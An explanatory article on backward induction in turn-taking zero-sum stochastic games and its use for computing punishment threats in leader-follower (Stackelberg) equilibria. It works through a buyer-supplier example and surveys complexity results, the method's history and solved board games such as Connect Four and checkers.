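# Backward induction in turn-taking zero-sum stochastic games and how it computes punishments

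## Turn-taking games, commitment and the problem of a broken agreement

Backward induction is a method for solving games that are certain to end. It starts with the last decisions, works out what each is worth to the players, and uses those values to evaluate the decisions before them, continuing back to the opening move. When two players take turns, chance events occur between their moves, and one player's gain is the other's loss, a single pass from the end gives the value of every position. This value is the payoff that one player can guarantee from there and that the opponent can hold them to.

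The same calculation is also a step in solving harder games, in which the players' interests conflict only in part. Two such players may want to follow a plan that suits them both, but the plan will hold only if neither gains by breaking it. Whether a player gains depends on how much the other can lower the deviator's payoff afterwards. Once the plan is broken, one player tries to lower that payoff and the deviator tries to keep it up, so the rest of play is a zero-sum game even though the original game was not.

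The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which the situation changes partly at random in response to the players' actions, in a 1953 paper. In his version, both players choose simultaneously. Work on turn-taking stochastic games, also called "turn-based" or "switching-control" games, began in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*.

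### The game

A turn-taking stochastic game has two players and a finite set of states. A state describes the present situation fully enough that nothing else about the past affects which actions are possible or what rewards they bring. At each state exactly one player, the acting player, chooses an action. Each player then receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and chance determines the next state. Both players know the rules, the current state and all past actions.

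The notation comes from Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2023), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, who use backward induction for exactly the purpose described above. They number the states from 1 to n. Play starts at state 1 and stops at state n, the end state. For every state s and action a,

- ap(s) is the acting player, 1 or 2;
- r₁(s,a) and r₂(s,a) are the rewards to player 1 and player 2;
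- P(s,a,s′) is the probability that the next state is s′.

The game must also be finite, so P(s,a,s′) may be positive only if s′ is greater than s, which means play always moves to a higher-numbered state. The exception is the end state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. Since there are n states, the players make at most n − 1 moves. For convenience, Zhang and colleagues also scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't change any player's preferences.

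A game that can revisit the same situation can still be made to meet the forward-only condition if it must stop after T periods. Adding the period number to the description of each state ("this situation, in period 4") gives a game that only moves forward, with up to T times as many states.

The graph form of a game lists each state once. The tree form has a separate entry for every possible history, so it can be far longer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of the game Nim in which two players take turns removing one or two matches, and whoever removes the last match wins. With 30 matches, a state is just the number of matches left and whose turn it is, which makes at most 62 combinations. The tree form lists separately each of the 1,346,269 orders in which the matches could be removed.

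A game is zero-sum if r₁(s,a) = −r₂(s,a) for every state s and action a, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Nim is zero-sum if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If the same player acts at every state, the game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty.

### A buyer and a supplier

The following game is small enough to solve by hand. Player 1 is called the leader and player 2 the follower, for reasons explained when commitment is introduced. The leader can be thought of as a buyer and the follower as a supplier who has already taken an order. Rewards are written as (leader, follower) and left unscaled to keep them whole numbers.

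| State | Acting player | Action | Rewards | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | follower | deliver | (0, 0) | B |
| A | follower | cheat | (0, 2) | C |
| B | leader | keep | (10, 0) | end |
| B | leader | pay | (6, 6) | end |
| C | leader | carry on | (3, 3) | end |
| C | leader | sue | (0, 0) | D with probability 1/2, otherwise end |
| D | follower | settle | (1, 1) | end |
| D | follower | fight | (0, 2) | end |

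The supplier either delivers the goods or cheats, which earns it 2 immediately. After a delivery, the buyer can keep the goods without paying, which gives the buyer 10 and the supplier nothing, or pay, which gives each of them 6. After cheating, the buyer can ignore it and continue doing business, or sue. Half of all suits fail, and the other half lead to state D, where the supplier settles or fights.

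Zhang and colleagues number A, B, C, D and the end as states 1 to 5. The only chance event follows "sue", with P(C, sue, D) = 1/2 and P(C, sue, end) = 1/2. The game is not zero-sum, because both players do better with "pay" than with "carry on".

A history is the sequence of states and actions in a play so far. For example, "A, cheat, C, sue" is a history, after which the play may move to D or end. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation in which a player might have to choose. In general, the choice may depend on the whole history as well as the current state, but a memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. Strategies may also be random, for instance "pay with probability 1/2".

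Players may want a strategy with memory, even though the state already contains everything that matters for the future, because they may wish to treat each other according to what they have done. The buyer's game needs no memory for this, because state C can arise only after cheating. In a larger game, an honest supplier might also arrive at C, perhaps after an accident in transit, and the buyer would need the history to tell the two cases apart. Memory can help even in much simpler games. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on games in which the follower can only stay or quit, and the leader's best strategy may still have to depend on the past.

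Onward utility is the expected sum of a player's rewards from the present state to the end. For a deterministic plan π, which fixes the actions of both players, the onward utility of player i at state s after history h is

uᵢ(h,s) = E[ rᵢ(s₁,a₁) + rᵢ(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₁ = s,

where the actions come from π and the later states come from the transition probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the buyer will sue at C and the supplier will settle at D. Then the onward utility at C is 0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for each of them. The 2 that the supplier made by cheating does not count here, because it lies in the past.

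### How the game goes when nobody can make a binding promise

Suppose each of the two players maximizes only their own payoff and knows that the other will do the same. We can then find the outcome by working backwards from the last state.

At D the supplier gets 1 by settling and 2 by fighting, so it fights. At C the buyer gets 3 by carrying on. Suing gives the buyer nothing immediately and leads at best to D, where the supplier fights and the buyer gets 0, so the buyer carries on. At B the buyer gets 10 by keeping the goods and 6 by paying, so it keeps the goods. At A the supplier gets 0 by delivering, then 0 again when the buyer keeps the goods. Cheating gives the supplier 2, then 3 when the buyer carries on, for a total of 5. The supplier therefore cheats, and the payoffs are (3, 5).

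Both players would have preferred delivery and payment, at (6, 6), which would make the buyer better off by 3 and the supplier by 1. But the buyer cannot bring this about by promising to pay after delivery. The supplier knows that once the goods have arrived, the buyer does better by keeping them without paying, so the promise is not credible.

A well-known relative of this example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot or to let the pot grow. Under backward induction, the first player ends the game immediately. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with payoffs of (1, 0) for stopping early and (2, 4) available later, and describes the result as a breakdown of backward induction. That seems a little harsh, because the result is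 correct for players who cannot make binding promises, just as (3, 5) is correct for the buyer and the supplier. The players miss the better outcome because they lack such promises, and finding out what promises could achieve requires solving a different problem.

### Commitment

In that different problem one player can commit. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied two firms selling the same product, one of which fixes and announces its quantity before the other decides. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, carry the idea over to games with many moves. The leader announces a strategy for the whole game and cannot undo it. The follower observes the announcement and then plays whatever is best for themselves. Writing σ₁ and σ₂ for the two strategies, the leader's problem is to

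maximise u₁(σ₁,σ₂), where σ₂ is a best response to σ₁.

If several responses are equally good for the follower, the usual convention is that the follower picks the one the leader likes most.

If the buyer commits to paying at B, the supplier compares 6 from delivering with 5 from cheating, and delivers. The buyer's payoff rises from 3 to 6 because the buyer has given up the option of keeping the goods for free. In general, being able to commit does not hurt a leader, because, as Bošanský and colleagues point out, the leader can always commit to the strategy they would have played in an ordinary equilibrium.

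A firm can commit itself by spending the money to build a factory. A promise about how to respond to future events is harder to make credible, and Bošanský and colleagues note that the leader must then have some means of enforcing the threats it contains. Their main practical example is security, where police who patrol airports and ports commit to a schedule, possibly a random one, and a would-be attacker observes it before choosing a target.

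### Recommendations, one step at a time

A leader who can commit can do still better by also advising the follower what to do. The follower is free to ignore the advice, so it has to be worth following.

Bošanský and colleagues give a small game that shows where the gain comes from. The follower moves first and may leave at once with a payoff of 2. If they stay, they go left or right, and the leader then chooses how the game finishes. With an ordinary commitment, the most the leader can get is 1, in an outcome that gives the follower 3. The leader can do better by tossing a fair coin when the follower is about to choose between left and right. On heads, the leader recommends "right" and then plays for the outcome (1, 3). On tails, the leader recommends "left" and then plays a mixture of outcomes worth (2, 1) on average. Before the toss, staying is worth 2 to the follower, the same as leaving,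 so the follower stays. The leader's average payoff is 1.5.

If the leader had announced the coin's result at the start, a follower who heard "left" would have known that continuing would bring only 1 and would have left with 2. The recommendation for a state must therefore stay secret until play reaches that state. Game theorists call this extensive-form correlation, after the "extensive form", a game written out move by move. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced the idea in a 2008 paper.

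Formally, the leader draws a deterministic plan π at random from an announced distribution Π, and reveals the recommended action only when the follower has to act. The follower has no reason to disobey if, at every state s that they can reach by obeying, after every such history h, and for every action a that they might be told to take,

(onward utility from obeying a) ≥ (onward utility from the best way of disobeying).

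The follower computes both sides after hearing a, since the recommendation may reveal something about what the leader will do. A plan that is best for the leader among those satisfying the condition is called a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium, or SEFCE.

If neither player can commit, the advice has to come from an outsider, and the condition has to hold for both players. The result is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE). *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2025) describes the outsider as a mediator who can recommend actions but not enforce them, and who stops advising any player who deviates.

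### What happens if the follower disobeys?

The right-hand side of the condition is awkward because the supplier cannot judge the offer without knowing what would happen at C. "Deliver, and then the buyer pays" describes only the on-path part of the game, where everyone follows the plan. C is off-path, meaning that play gets there only if somebody breaks the plan. So a plan has to include a response to disobedience at every point where the follower could disobey, even though nobody expects to use any of these responses.

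The leader's response to cheating also affects its own payoff. If the buyer means to carry on after the supplier cheats, cheating is worth 2 + 3 = 5 to the supplier, so any plan that gets the goods delivered must offer at least 5. The buyer can offer that without always paying. Committing to pay with probability p gives the supplier 6p and the buyer 10 − 4p, and 6p reaches 5 when p is 5/6. The buyer's payoff is then 6⅔, compared with 6 from always paying. If the buyer could make cheating less attractive, it could lower p further and keep more.

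A buyer without commitment would never sue, because suing gives the buyer less than carrying on. It also leaves the supplier with less than the 3 they would otherwise collect at C, but how much less doesn't depend only on the buyer. The suit may fail by chance, and if it succeeds, the supplier moves again at D and will choose with their own payoff in mind. The harm the buyer can do therefore has to be calculated against a supplier who resists it as well as possible.

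The punishment subproblem is to find, for each state where the follower might disobey, the most the follower can get by disobeying if the leader then does everything possible to keep the follower's payoff down. This is the state's punishment value, uᵖ(s), which Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer call the "utility under punishment". After the deviation, only the follower's rewards count, with the follower maximising their sum and the leader minimising it. The result is a zero-sum game on the same states, with the same acting players and chance moves, and backward induction solves it.

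## Backward induction step by step, and what it costs

In the punishment game only the follower's rewards, r₂, count. Write V(s) for the expected total that the follower collects from state s to the end when the follower tries to raise it and the leader tries to lower it, both as well as they can. The end state pays nothing, so V(end) = 0. At any other state s, an action a is worth

Q(s,a) = r₂(s,a) + Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)

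to the follower, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the reward now plus the average value of what comes next. If the follower acts at s, V(s) is the largest of these numbers. If the leader acts, it is the smallest.

Play only moves to higher-numbered states, so every V(s′) in the sum belongs to a state after s. Working from the highest number to the lowest therefore produces each value before any other state needs it:

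```
V[n] = 0
for s = n-1 down to 1:
    for each action a at s:
        Q[a] = r2(s,a) + sum over s' > s of P(s,a,s') * V[s']
    if the follower acts at s:
        V[s] = largest Q[a]
    else:
        V[s] = smallest Q[a]
    choice[s] = an action whose Q[a] equals V[s]
```

At the follower's states, V(s) is the punishment value uᵖ(s). The values at the leader's states are intermediate results used to compute the values at the follower's earlier states.

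### The supplier under threat

In the buyer and supplier's game the pass runs through D, C, B and A.

| State | Acting player | Worth of each action to the supplier | V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | supplier | settle: 1; fight: 2 | 2 | fight |
| C | buyer | carry on: 3; sue: 0 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 | 1 | sue |
| B | buyer | keep: 0; pay: 6 | 0 | keep |
| A | supplier | deliver: 0 + 0 = 0; cheat: 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | cheat |

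Cheating is worth 3 to the supplier if the buyer punishes it as hard as possible, and 5 if the buyer carries on as though nothing had happened. The players make the same choices as they would if they could not make promises, except at C, where the buyer now sues. The calculation ignores the buyer's own loss from suing.

The 3 is the average of two outcomes. If the suit fails, the supplier ends with the 2 it made by cheating, and if the suit succeeds, it fights and ends with 4. The calculation also relies on the supplier making its best choice at D. A buyer who assumed that the supplier would settle there would get V(D) = 1, V(C) = ½ and V(A) = 2½, and would underestimate the temptation to cheat.

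### Why the values are exact

The recursion looks plausible, but it needs a proof, because a player might do better with some cleverer strategy that remembers the past or tosses coins. Two statements hold at every state s:

- A follower who plays the recorded choices from s onwards gets at least V(s) on average, whatever the leader does.
- A leader who plays the recorded choices from s onwards holds the follower to at most V(s) on average, whatever the follower does.

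Both statements hold at the end state, where no player receives anything. Take an earlier state s and suppose both hold at all later states.

Suppose the follower acts at s. If they play the recorded choice a*, they collect r₂(s,a*) and move to some later state s′, from which they can secure at least V(s′). Averaged over the chance move, their total is at least Q(s,a*), which equals V(s). The leader can also hold the follower to V(s). If the follower plays any action a, they collect r₂(s,a), and the leader's recorded choices hold them to at most V(s′) from the next state. Their average total is then at most Q(s,a), which is at most V(s) because V(s) is the largest value of Q(s,a) over the actions at s. Choosing an action at random doesn't help the follower, because it gives them an average of numbers that are all at most V(s).

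If the leader acts at s, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged. The leader's recorded choice reduces the follower's total to the smallest Q(s,a), and any other action or lottery over actions leaves the follower with at least that much. So both statements hold at s and, by induction, at every state back to state 1.

Memory gives a player no advantage, because the rewards and transition probabilities from s′ onward are the same after every history. A strategy may play differently at s′ depending on how the game got there, but once the history is fixed, the rest of the strategy is one way of playing from s′, and the two statements already cover every way of playing from s′.

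The proof gives each player a deterministic, memoryless strategy that is optimal from every state, including states that arise only after a mistake. Such a pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues use one as their punishment strategy. The leader can then start punishing at any state where the follower deviates, without computing a new response for each deviation.

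### Lotteries and ties

Zero-sum games often have a value only if the players can randomize. In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment, and one of them wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If either player has to fix heads or tails in advance, that player can't guarantee anything better than losing a penny. Each player can guarantee breaking even on average only by tossing the coin, and because both can do this, the game's value is zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value when players can randomize, a result known as the minimax theorem.

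When players take turns there is no gap to close, because whoever moves second has seen the first move. One can check this in the buyer's game by writing out every memoryless, deterministic strategy. The entries are the supplier's expected payoffs from state A:

| Supplier | keep, carry on | keep, sue | pay, carry on | pay, sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliver | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| cheat, then fight | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
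| cheat, then settle | 5 | 2½ | 5 | 2½ |

The smallest entries in the three rows are 0, 3 and 2½, so the supplier can guarantee 3. The largest entries in the four columns are 5, 3, 6 and 6, so the buyer can hold the supplier to 3. These values are equal, so neither player needs to randomize. They meet in the cell where the supplier cheats and fights and the buyer keeps and sues.

The table also grows too quickly to be practical for large games. If each player acts at 20 states and has two actions at each, each player has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strategies, and the table has more than a trillion cells. For the same game, backward induction compares two numbers at each of the 40 states.

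A lottery cannot lower the value at C either. If the buyer sues with probability q, the supplier gets 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q at C, which is smallest when the buyer always sues. Lotteries can matter when players move simultaneously, a case covered later.

Ties are also harmless. If two actions give the same best Q(s,a), the program may record either, because the values of earlier states depend only on V(s), not on which action produced it. Zhang and colleagues note that the choice among equally good punishment strategies does not affect their results.

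That is not true of backward induction in general. Suppose keeping the goods in the buyer's game is worth 6 to the buyer instead of 10, the same as paying. A buyer without commitment is now indifferent at B, but the supplier is not. If the buyer breaks the tie by paying, delivery is worth 6 to the supplier, so the supplier delivers and the payoffs are (6, 6). If the buyer breaks it by keeping the goods, the supplier cheats and the payoffs are (3, 5). This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because two actions that are equally good for one player are equally good for the other.

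### The number of steps and the length of the numbers

For each possible transition, the program multiplies the probability by a value it already has and adds the result to a running total. The buyer's game has nine transitions, two of them from "sue". With n states and m actions at each, an action at state s can lead to at most n − s later states, so the whole pass takes at most m × n(n − 1)/2 multiplications, which is less than n²m. For 1,000 states and 10 actions that is 4,995,000 multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Most games need far fewer, because an action usually leads to only a few states.

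Counting multiplications can understate the computation required if the numbers become very long. Suppose all rewards and probabilities are multiples of 2^(−L), so each has at most L binary digits after the point. Then V(s) is a multiple of 2^(−(n−s)L). This holds at state n − 1, where V is just a reward. At an earlier state, the program multiplies a probability with at most L digits by the value of a later state with at most (n − s − 1)L digits, so the product has at most (n − s)L digits. Adding the reward does not lengthen it, and neither does taking the largest or smallest of several numbers, which only selects one of them.

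So each step back adds at most L digits. With 1,000 states and L = 10, a value has at most 9,990 binary digits after the point. The length grows only in proportion to the size of the game, and the total work stays polynomial. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the follower's utilities in their larger algorithm. Values can need more digits as the game gets longer. For example, if a player collects a reward of 1 only after winning 50 fair coin tosses in a row, the value at the start is 2^−50, which takes 50 binary digits to write exactly.

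The argument also works for probabilities such as 1/3, which are not multiples of any 2^−L. If all rewards and probabilities are multiples of 1/d for some whole number d, then V(s) is a multiple of 1/d^(n−s).

### One value for each state, or one for each history

All of this assumes the graph form. Backward induction also works on the tree form and gives the same values, but it may compute the same value many times.

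Nim shows how large the difference gets. Suppose players take one or two matches per turn and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who faces no matches has already lost. With one or two left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five, that player can leave three and win. In general, the player to move loses exactly when the number of matches is a multiple of three. Starting from 30, the second player therefore wins by always leaving a multiple of three. Backward induction finds this by evaluating each of the 62 combinations of matches and player once, comparing at most two moves at each.

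The number of complete ways to play a game with k matches is the number for k − 1 plus the number for k − 2, because the first move removes one match or two. These are the Fibonacci numbers, which give 1,346,269 for 30 matches. Counting unfinished histories too, the tree has 3,524,577 entries. There are 987 ways to get from 30 matches down to 15, and the tree repeats the rest of the game after each of them. With 60 matches, the graph form has 122 combinations, while there are 2,504,730,781,961 complete plays.

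Merging histories this way is safe because a state's value in a zero-sum game does not depend on how play reached it. It would not be safe in the leader's original problem, where the best plan at a state may depend on earlier play.

### When the deadline is a long number

When a game must stop after H steps and its states include the period number, backward induction computes the values of all the states in the last period, then those in the period before, and so on. Its running time is proportional to H. Whether that is fast relative to the length of the game's description depends on how H is written. Writing 1,000,000 in binary takes only 20 digits, and each additional digit doubles the number of periods, so the running time can be exponential in the length of the description.

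In general, there is no fast way to avoid going through all the periods. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues showed this in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) for Markov decision processes, which have only one player. "Value iteration" is the usual name there for the same recursion with a maximum at every state, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. The paper proves that deciding whether a given action is the best first move with H steps remaining is EXPTIME-complete when H is written in binary. This puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time and rules out any polynomial-time method. The question had been open since 1987, when Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis settled the easier case in which H is no more than polynomially large.

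The zero-sum game is at least as hard as the one-player problem, which is a special case of it. It is also no harder in this sense, because backward induction through all H periods takes only exponential time.

Memory can also be a problem, even though the program needs only the next period's values to compute the current ones. Balaji and colleagues point out that the values may halve at each step, so after H steps they can have exponentially many digits. Even one value may then take too much room to store.

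Balaji and colleagues prove hardness by using the recursion to simulate a computer. They start with a short program that runs H times in a row. Each line sets a variable to the larger of two sums of two variables, for instance x ← max(x + y, y + y). Each variable becomes a state and each sum becomes an action. In the example, x + y becomes an action that leads to x or to y with probability ½ each, and y + y becomes an action that leads to y for certain. After i periods, the value of each state is the value of its variable divided by 2^i. The rest of the proof shows that such programs, repeated often enough, can simulate any computation that takes exponential time.

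The hardness comes from long deadlines and does not affect a game whose description lists all its states, such as the games Zhang and colleagues treat. The 2018 paper left open the related question of how hard it is to decide whether some strategy reaches a given expected reward by a deadline written in binary.

### Where the method comes from

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo presented an analysis of chess in 1912 and published it the following year. He did not use backward induction in it, according to *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) by Schwalbe and Walker, who translated the paper into English. However, textbooks often trace the method to him. Ken Binmore's *Fun and Games* (1992), for example, credits him with using it.

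Zermelo considered two-player games without chance in which the players' interests are strictly opposed. He allowed only finitely many positions, and he counted two positions as different if a different player was to move or if one side had already castled. This is close to the modern idea of a state. But he set no rule to stop the game, so play could go on forever, and backward induction would then have no final position to start from.

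Zermelo first asked what it means, mathematically, to be in a winning position. He argued that White can force a win from position q within r moves exactly when there is a set of continuations that meets two conditions. Every continuation in the set must end in a win for White within r moves. And wherever Black could have moved differently, the set must contain another continuation that agrees with the first up to that point and then follows Black's alternative. Such a set is in effect a strategy, written as the list of games it can lead to. He defined a similar set for White's ability to avoid losing.

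Zermelo was more interested in how long a win can take, and claimed that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than there are positions. He argued that if a win took longer, some position would come up twice, and White could have played the first time as they did the second. In 1927, Dénes König pointed out that this argument had a gap, because Black may respond differently the first time. Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to König's paper.

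László Kalmár, another Hungarian mathematician, rescued the original idea a year or so later and extended it to games with infinitely many positions. His result contains a forerunner of the memoryless strategies above. Kalmár distinguished tactics that depend only on the current position from tactics that may use the whole history, and showed that a player who can force a win can do it with the simpler kind. He also described player A's winning positions as the smallest set that follows two rules:

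- if A is to move and can reach a position in the set, the current position belongs to it;
- if B is to move and every move leads into the set, the current position belongs to it.

These two rules have the same form as the recursion for V, since A needs only one good move, while all of B's moves must be bad. Still, Schwalbe and Walker reject the claim that Kalmár's proof used backward induction. They seem right, because his games may have no last position to start from.

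The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and Harold Kuhn was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction, in 1953. The proof above directly implies the result now often called Zermelo's theorem, that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. If chess has a rule that makes every game end, and a win for White counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then the value of the opening position must be one of these three numbers.

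Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), published the same year as Kuhn's paper, introduced chance. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that such games have an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. His games end with probability 1 but not necessarily by a fixed date, so his result is more general than the finite case needs, and a single backward pass is not enough to find the values.

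### Board games solved from the end

Programmers have applied the same method to board games on a very large scale, usually under the name "retrograde analysis". In a game without chance, a program can also start from a position known to be lost and find all positions that can move to it, which are wins for the player to move, instead of visiting each position and examining its moves. According to *Compressed Game Solving* (2024), the total work is proportional to the number of positions solved, although this is hard to achieve in practice when the sets of won and lost positions do not fit in memory.

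Backward induction can solve Connect Four in a single pass because each move adds a disc and none is ever removed, so the number of discs puts the positions in order. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, first worked forward to list all 4,531,985,219,092 positions that can arise. He then started from the 1,459,332,899 positions with a full board and went back one disc at a time. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If there is no such move but one leads to a draw, the position is drawn, and otherwise it is lost. The program stores and processes whole sets of positions as compressed yes-or-no functions, and it took 47 hours on a single processor core. A research group had estimated in 2014 that its own method would take 93 days. The result agrees with the solutions that James Allen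 and Victor Allis found independently in 1988: the first player can force a win. Of the seven opening moves, only the centre column wins, while two others draw and four lose.

Irving (2014), in *Pentago is a First Player Win*, solved a larger game the same way. In pentago, players place stones on a 6 × 6 board and rotate a quarter of it after each placement, trying to get five in a row. Stones never leave the board, so Irving could work backward by the number of stones through 3,009,081,623,421,558 positions, counting symmetric ones once. The computer had to hold only two layers at a time because each layer depends only on the next. Even so, these would have taken up to 213 terabytes before compression. The calculation ran for four hours on 98,304 threads of a supercomputer. Irving used one function for both players, which reverses the sign of the opponent's value after each possible move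 and takes the largest result. This is equivalent to taking a maximum at one player's states and a minimum at the other's.

Checkers cannot be solved in a single backward pass, because kings can move backward and the same position may come up again. Part of the game can still be ordered, since captured pieces never return and ordinary pieces only move forward until they become kings. In *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) solved positions with fewer pieces first. Among positions with the same number of pieces, they started with those that had more kings, and then with those whose most advanced ordinary piece was closest to promotion. This divided the positions with five pieces on each side, about 8.6 trillion of them, into 630 slices, the largest of which had 171 billion positions.

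The program solves the slices in backward order, as the recursion does with states. Within a slice, it first marks every position as unknown, then fills in those that captures or forward moves already settle. After that, it sweeps the slice repeatedly, sometimes 100 times or more, marking more wins and losses until nothing changes. Any position still without a winner is a draw, because neither player can force a win. The group spent about 40% of the running time checking the results, since an error in one slice would spread to every slice that depends on it.

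Working back from the end was not enough to solve checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The databases, which the group completed in 2005, cover the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, about one in 13 million. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) combined them with a search forward from the opening, which followed lines of play only until they reached a position in the databases. The search could skip most positions because proving that a player can at least draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The proof showed that checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly.

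The Royal Game of Ur, an ancient race game for two players with seven pieces each, adds dice. *The size of Ur* counts 137,913,936 positions by adding up the ways to place the pieces. A piece that has finished the course never comes back, so the large steps again have an order. One can first solve the positions in which each player has one piece left, then those with two against one, and so on. But players can hit each other's pieces and send them back to the start, so positions can recur within each step.

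Even the simplest position refers to itself, as *King of Ur* shows. Suppose that each player has one piece left and needs to roll exactly 1, which has probability 1/4. A player who misses passes the turn, and the opponent is then in the same situation. If p is the probability that the player to roll wins, then

p = 1/4 + 3/4 × (1 − p),

so p = 4/7. No ordering of the states produces this number, because p appears on both sides, but solving one equation does. If one player needs a 2 instead, there are two such equations, one for each player's turn, and the player who needs a 2 wins with probability 116/161, or about 0.72, when it is their turn to roll.

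Solving millions of such equations directly would be impractical, especially because each player's choice of the best move for each roll adds maximums and minimums. *King of Ur* instead starts with a guess for every position and applies the recursion repeatedly. In the last example, a guess of ½ for each player gives about 0.70 after one round for the player who needs a 2, and after five rounds the probabilities are correct to two decimal places.

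## Why the leader can threaten the worst punishment at no cost

The buyer loses nothing by announcing the harshest threat, as long as the supplier then delivers and nobody has to sue. Suing would mean giving up the 3 the buyer could get by carrying on after the supplier cheated, but the buyer only faces that loss if the threat fails. It therefore doesn't need a milder threat that balances its own loss against the pressure on the supplier.

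### Replacing a threat with the harshest one

Suppose the leader has a plan that the follower is willing to obey, with threats of any kind attached to it. The argument has three premises:

1. The leader's off-path choices affect the leader's payoff only through the follower's temptation to disobey. While the follower obeys, play stays on the path, and neither player collects any reward from an off-path state.
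2. Whatever the leader has planned off the path, a follower who has just disobeyed and arrived at state s′ can still get at least V(s′) from there on. They only have to make the choices that backward induction recorded, which guarantee that much against any leader.
3. If the leader also makes the recorded choices, the follower can get V(s′) but no more.

Suppose the leader replaces every threat in the plan with the recorded choices. The follower's payoff from obeying stays the same, because nothing on the path changes, and the best payoff from disobeying stays the same or falls. The follower therefore still obeys, and both players get the same payoffs as before.

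Zhang and colleagues call this a standard observation and base their algorithm on it. It makes the problem much simpler, because the leader might otherwise have to weigh their own payoff against deterrence for every possible act of disobedience. With the harshest threat, the leader's own rewards can be ignored once the follower disobeys, and the rest of play is a zero-sum game.

The substitution can also help the leader. When disobeying is less attractive, the follower is willing to obey plans they would have rejected before, and some of these may suit the leader better.

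### What the threat is worth to the buyer

If the buyer pays with probability p, the supplier gets 6p and the buyer gets 10 − 4p. The buyer therefore wants the lowest p at which 6p is at least what the supplier would get by cheating. That amount depends on what the buyer has threatened to do at C.

| Threat at C | Value of cheating to the supplier | Lowest p that works | Buyer's payoff if the supplier delivers | Buyer's payoff if the supplier cheats |
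|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry on | 5 | 5/6 | 20/3 | 3 |
| sue with probability 1/2 | 4 | 2/3 | 22/3 | 1½ |
| sue | 3 | 1/2 | 8 | 0 |

If the buyer threatens to sue, it must promise the supplier 3, so it pays half the time and gets 8. If it threatens only to carry on, it must promise 5, and it gets 20/3, or about 6.67. The harsher threat therefore gains the buyer 4/3, although the buyer never carries it out. If the buyer threatens to sue with probability x and otherwise carry on, cheating is worth 5 − 2x to the supplier, and the buyer gets (20 + 4x)/3.

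The buyer has to keep the result of the payment lottery secret until the goods arrive, because a supplier who knew it would not be paid would cheat.

A harsher threat doesn't help the leader if the follower would obey a milder one. Suppose the buyer had to commit either to always paying or to never paying. It would choose to always pay. The supplier would then get 6 by delivering, compared with 5 for refusing under the milder threat or 3 under the harsher one. It would deliver under either threat, and the buyer would get 6. So the leader never needs a threat other than the harshest, but a milder one is sometimes just as good.

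Threats also matter only if the leader still has a move to make after the follower disobeys. *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) gives an example where the leader has none. The follower can exit, which gives both players 0, or stay, after which the leader chooses between the payoffs (10, −1) and (−1, 1). A leader without commitment would take the 10, so the follower exits. The leader cannot punish the follower for exiting, so it has to promise the follower at least 0 for staying. It can do this by committing to choose each outcome half the time, which gives the follower exactly 0. The follower is then indifferent and, by the usual convention, stays, so the leader gets 4.5.

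Ling and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the trade-offs between the players' payoffs in games too large to search completely, but they still compute punishments by backward induction. They call the harshest punishment the "grim strategy" and require it to be optimal from every state, because otherwise the leader could play arbitrarily at states that the grim strategy itself never reaches. The "minimum required incentive" for an action is the most the follower could get from any other action if the leader then played grimly. For "deliver", it is 3.

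### The punishment amplifier

Zhang and colleagues make the substitution precise with a rule that they call the punishment amplifier. It turns any deterministic plan π into a new plan with the harshest threats. Let π₂ be the pair of strategies that backward induction finds when the leader tries to minimise the follower's payoff. At state s after history h, the new plan is as follows:

- if every action in h agrees with π, keep the action in π;
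- if the follower was the first to depart from π, switch to the action in π₂;
- if the leader was the first to depart from π, keep the action in π.

For a random plan Π, the leader applies the rule to each deterministic plan that Π might select and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues write the result as pa(Π, {2}), where the 2 means that the rule punishes only player 2.

The test compares actions, not states, so bad luck doesn't count as disobedience. If an accident in transit that both players could see brought an honest supplier to C, the buyer would continue with the original plan.

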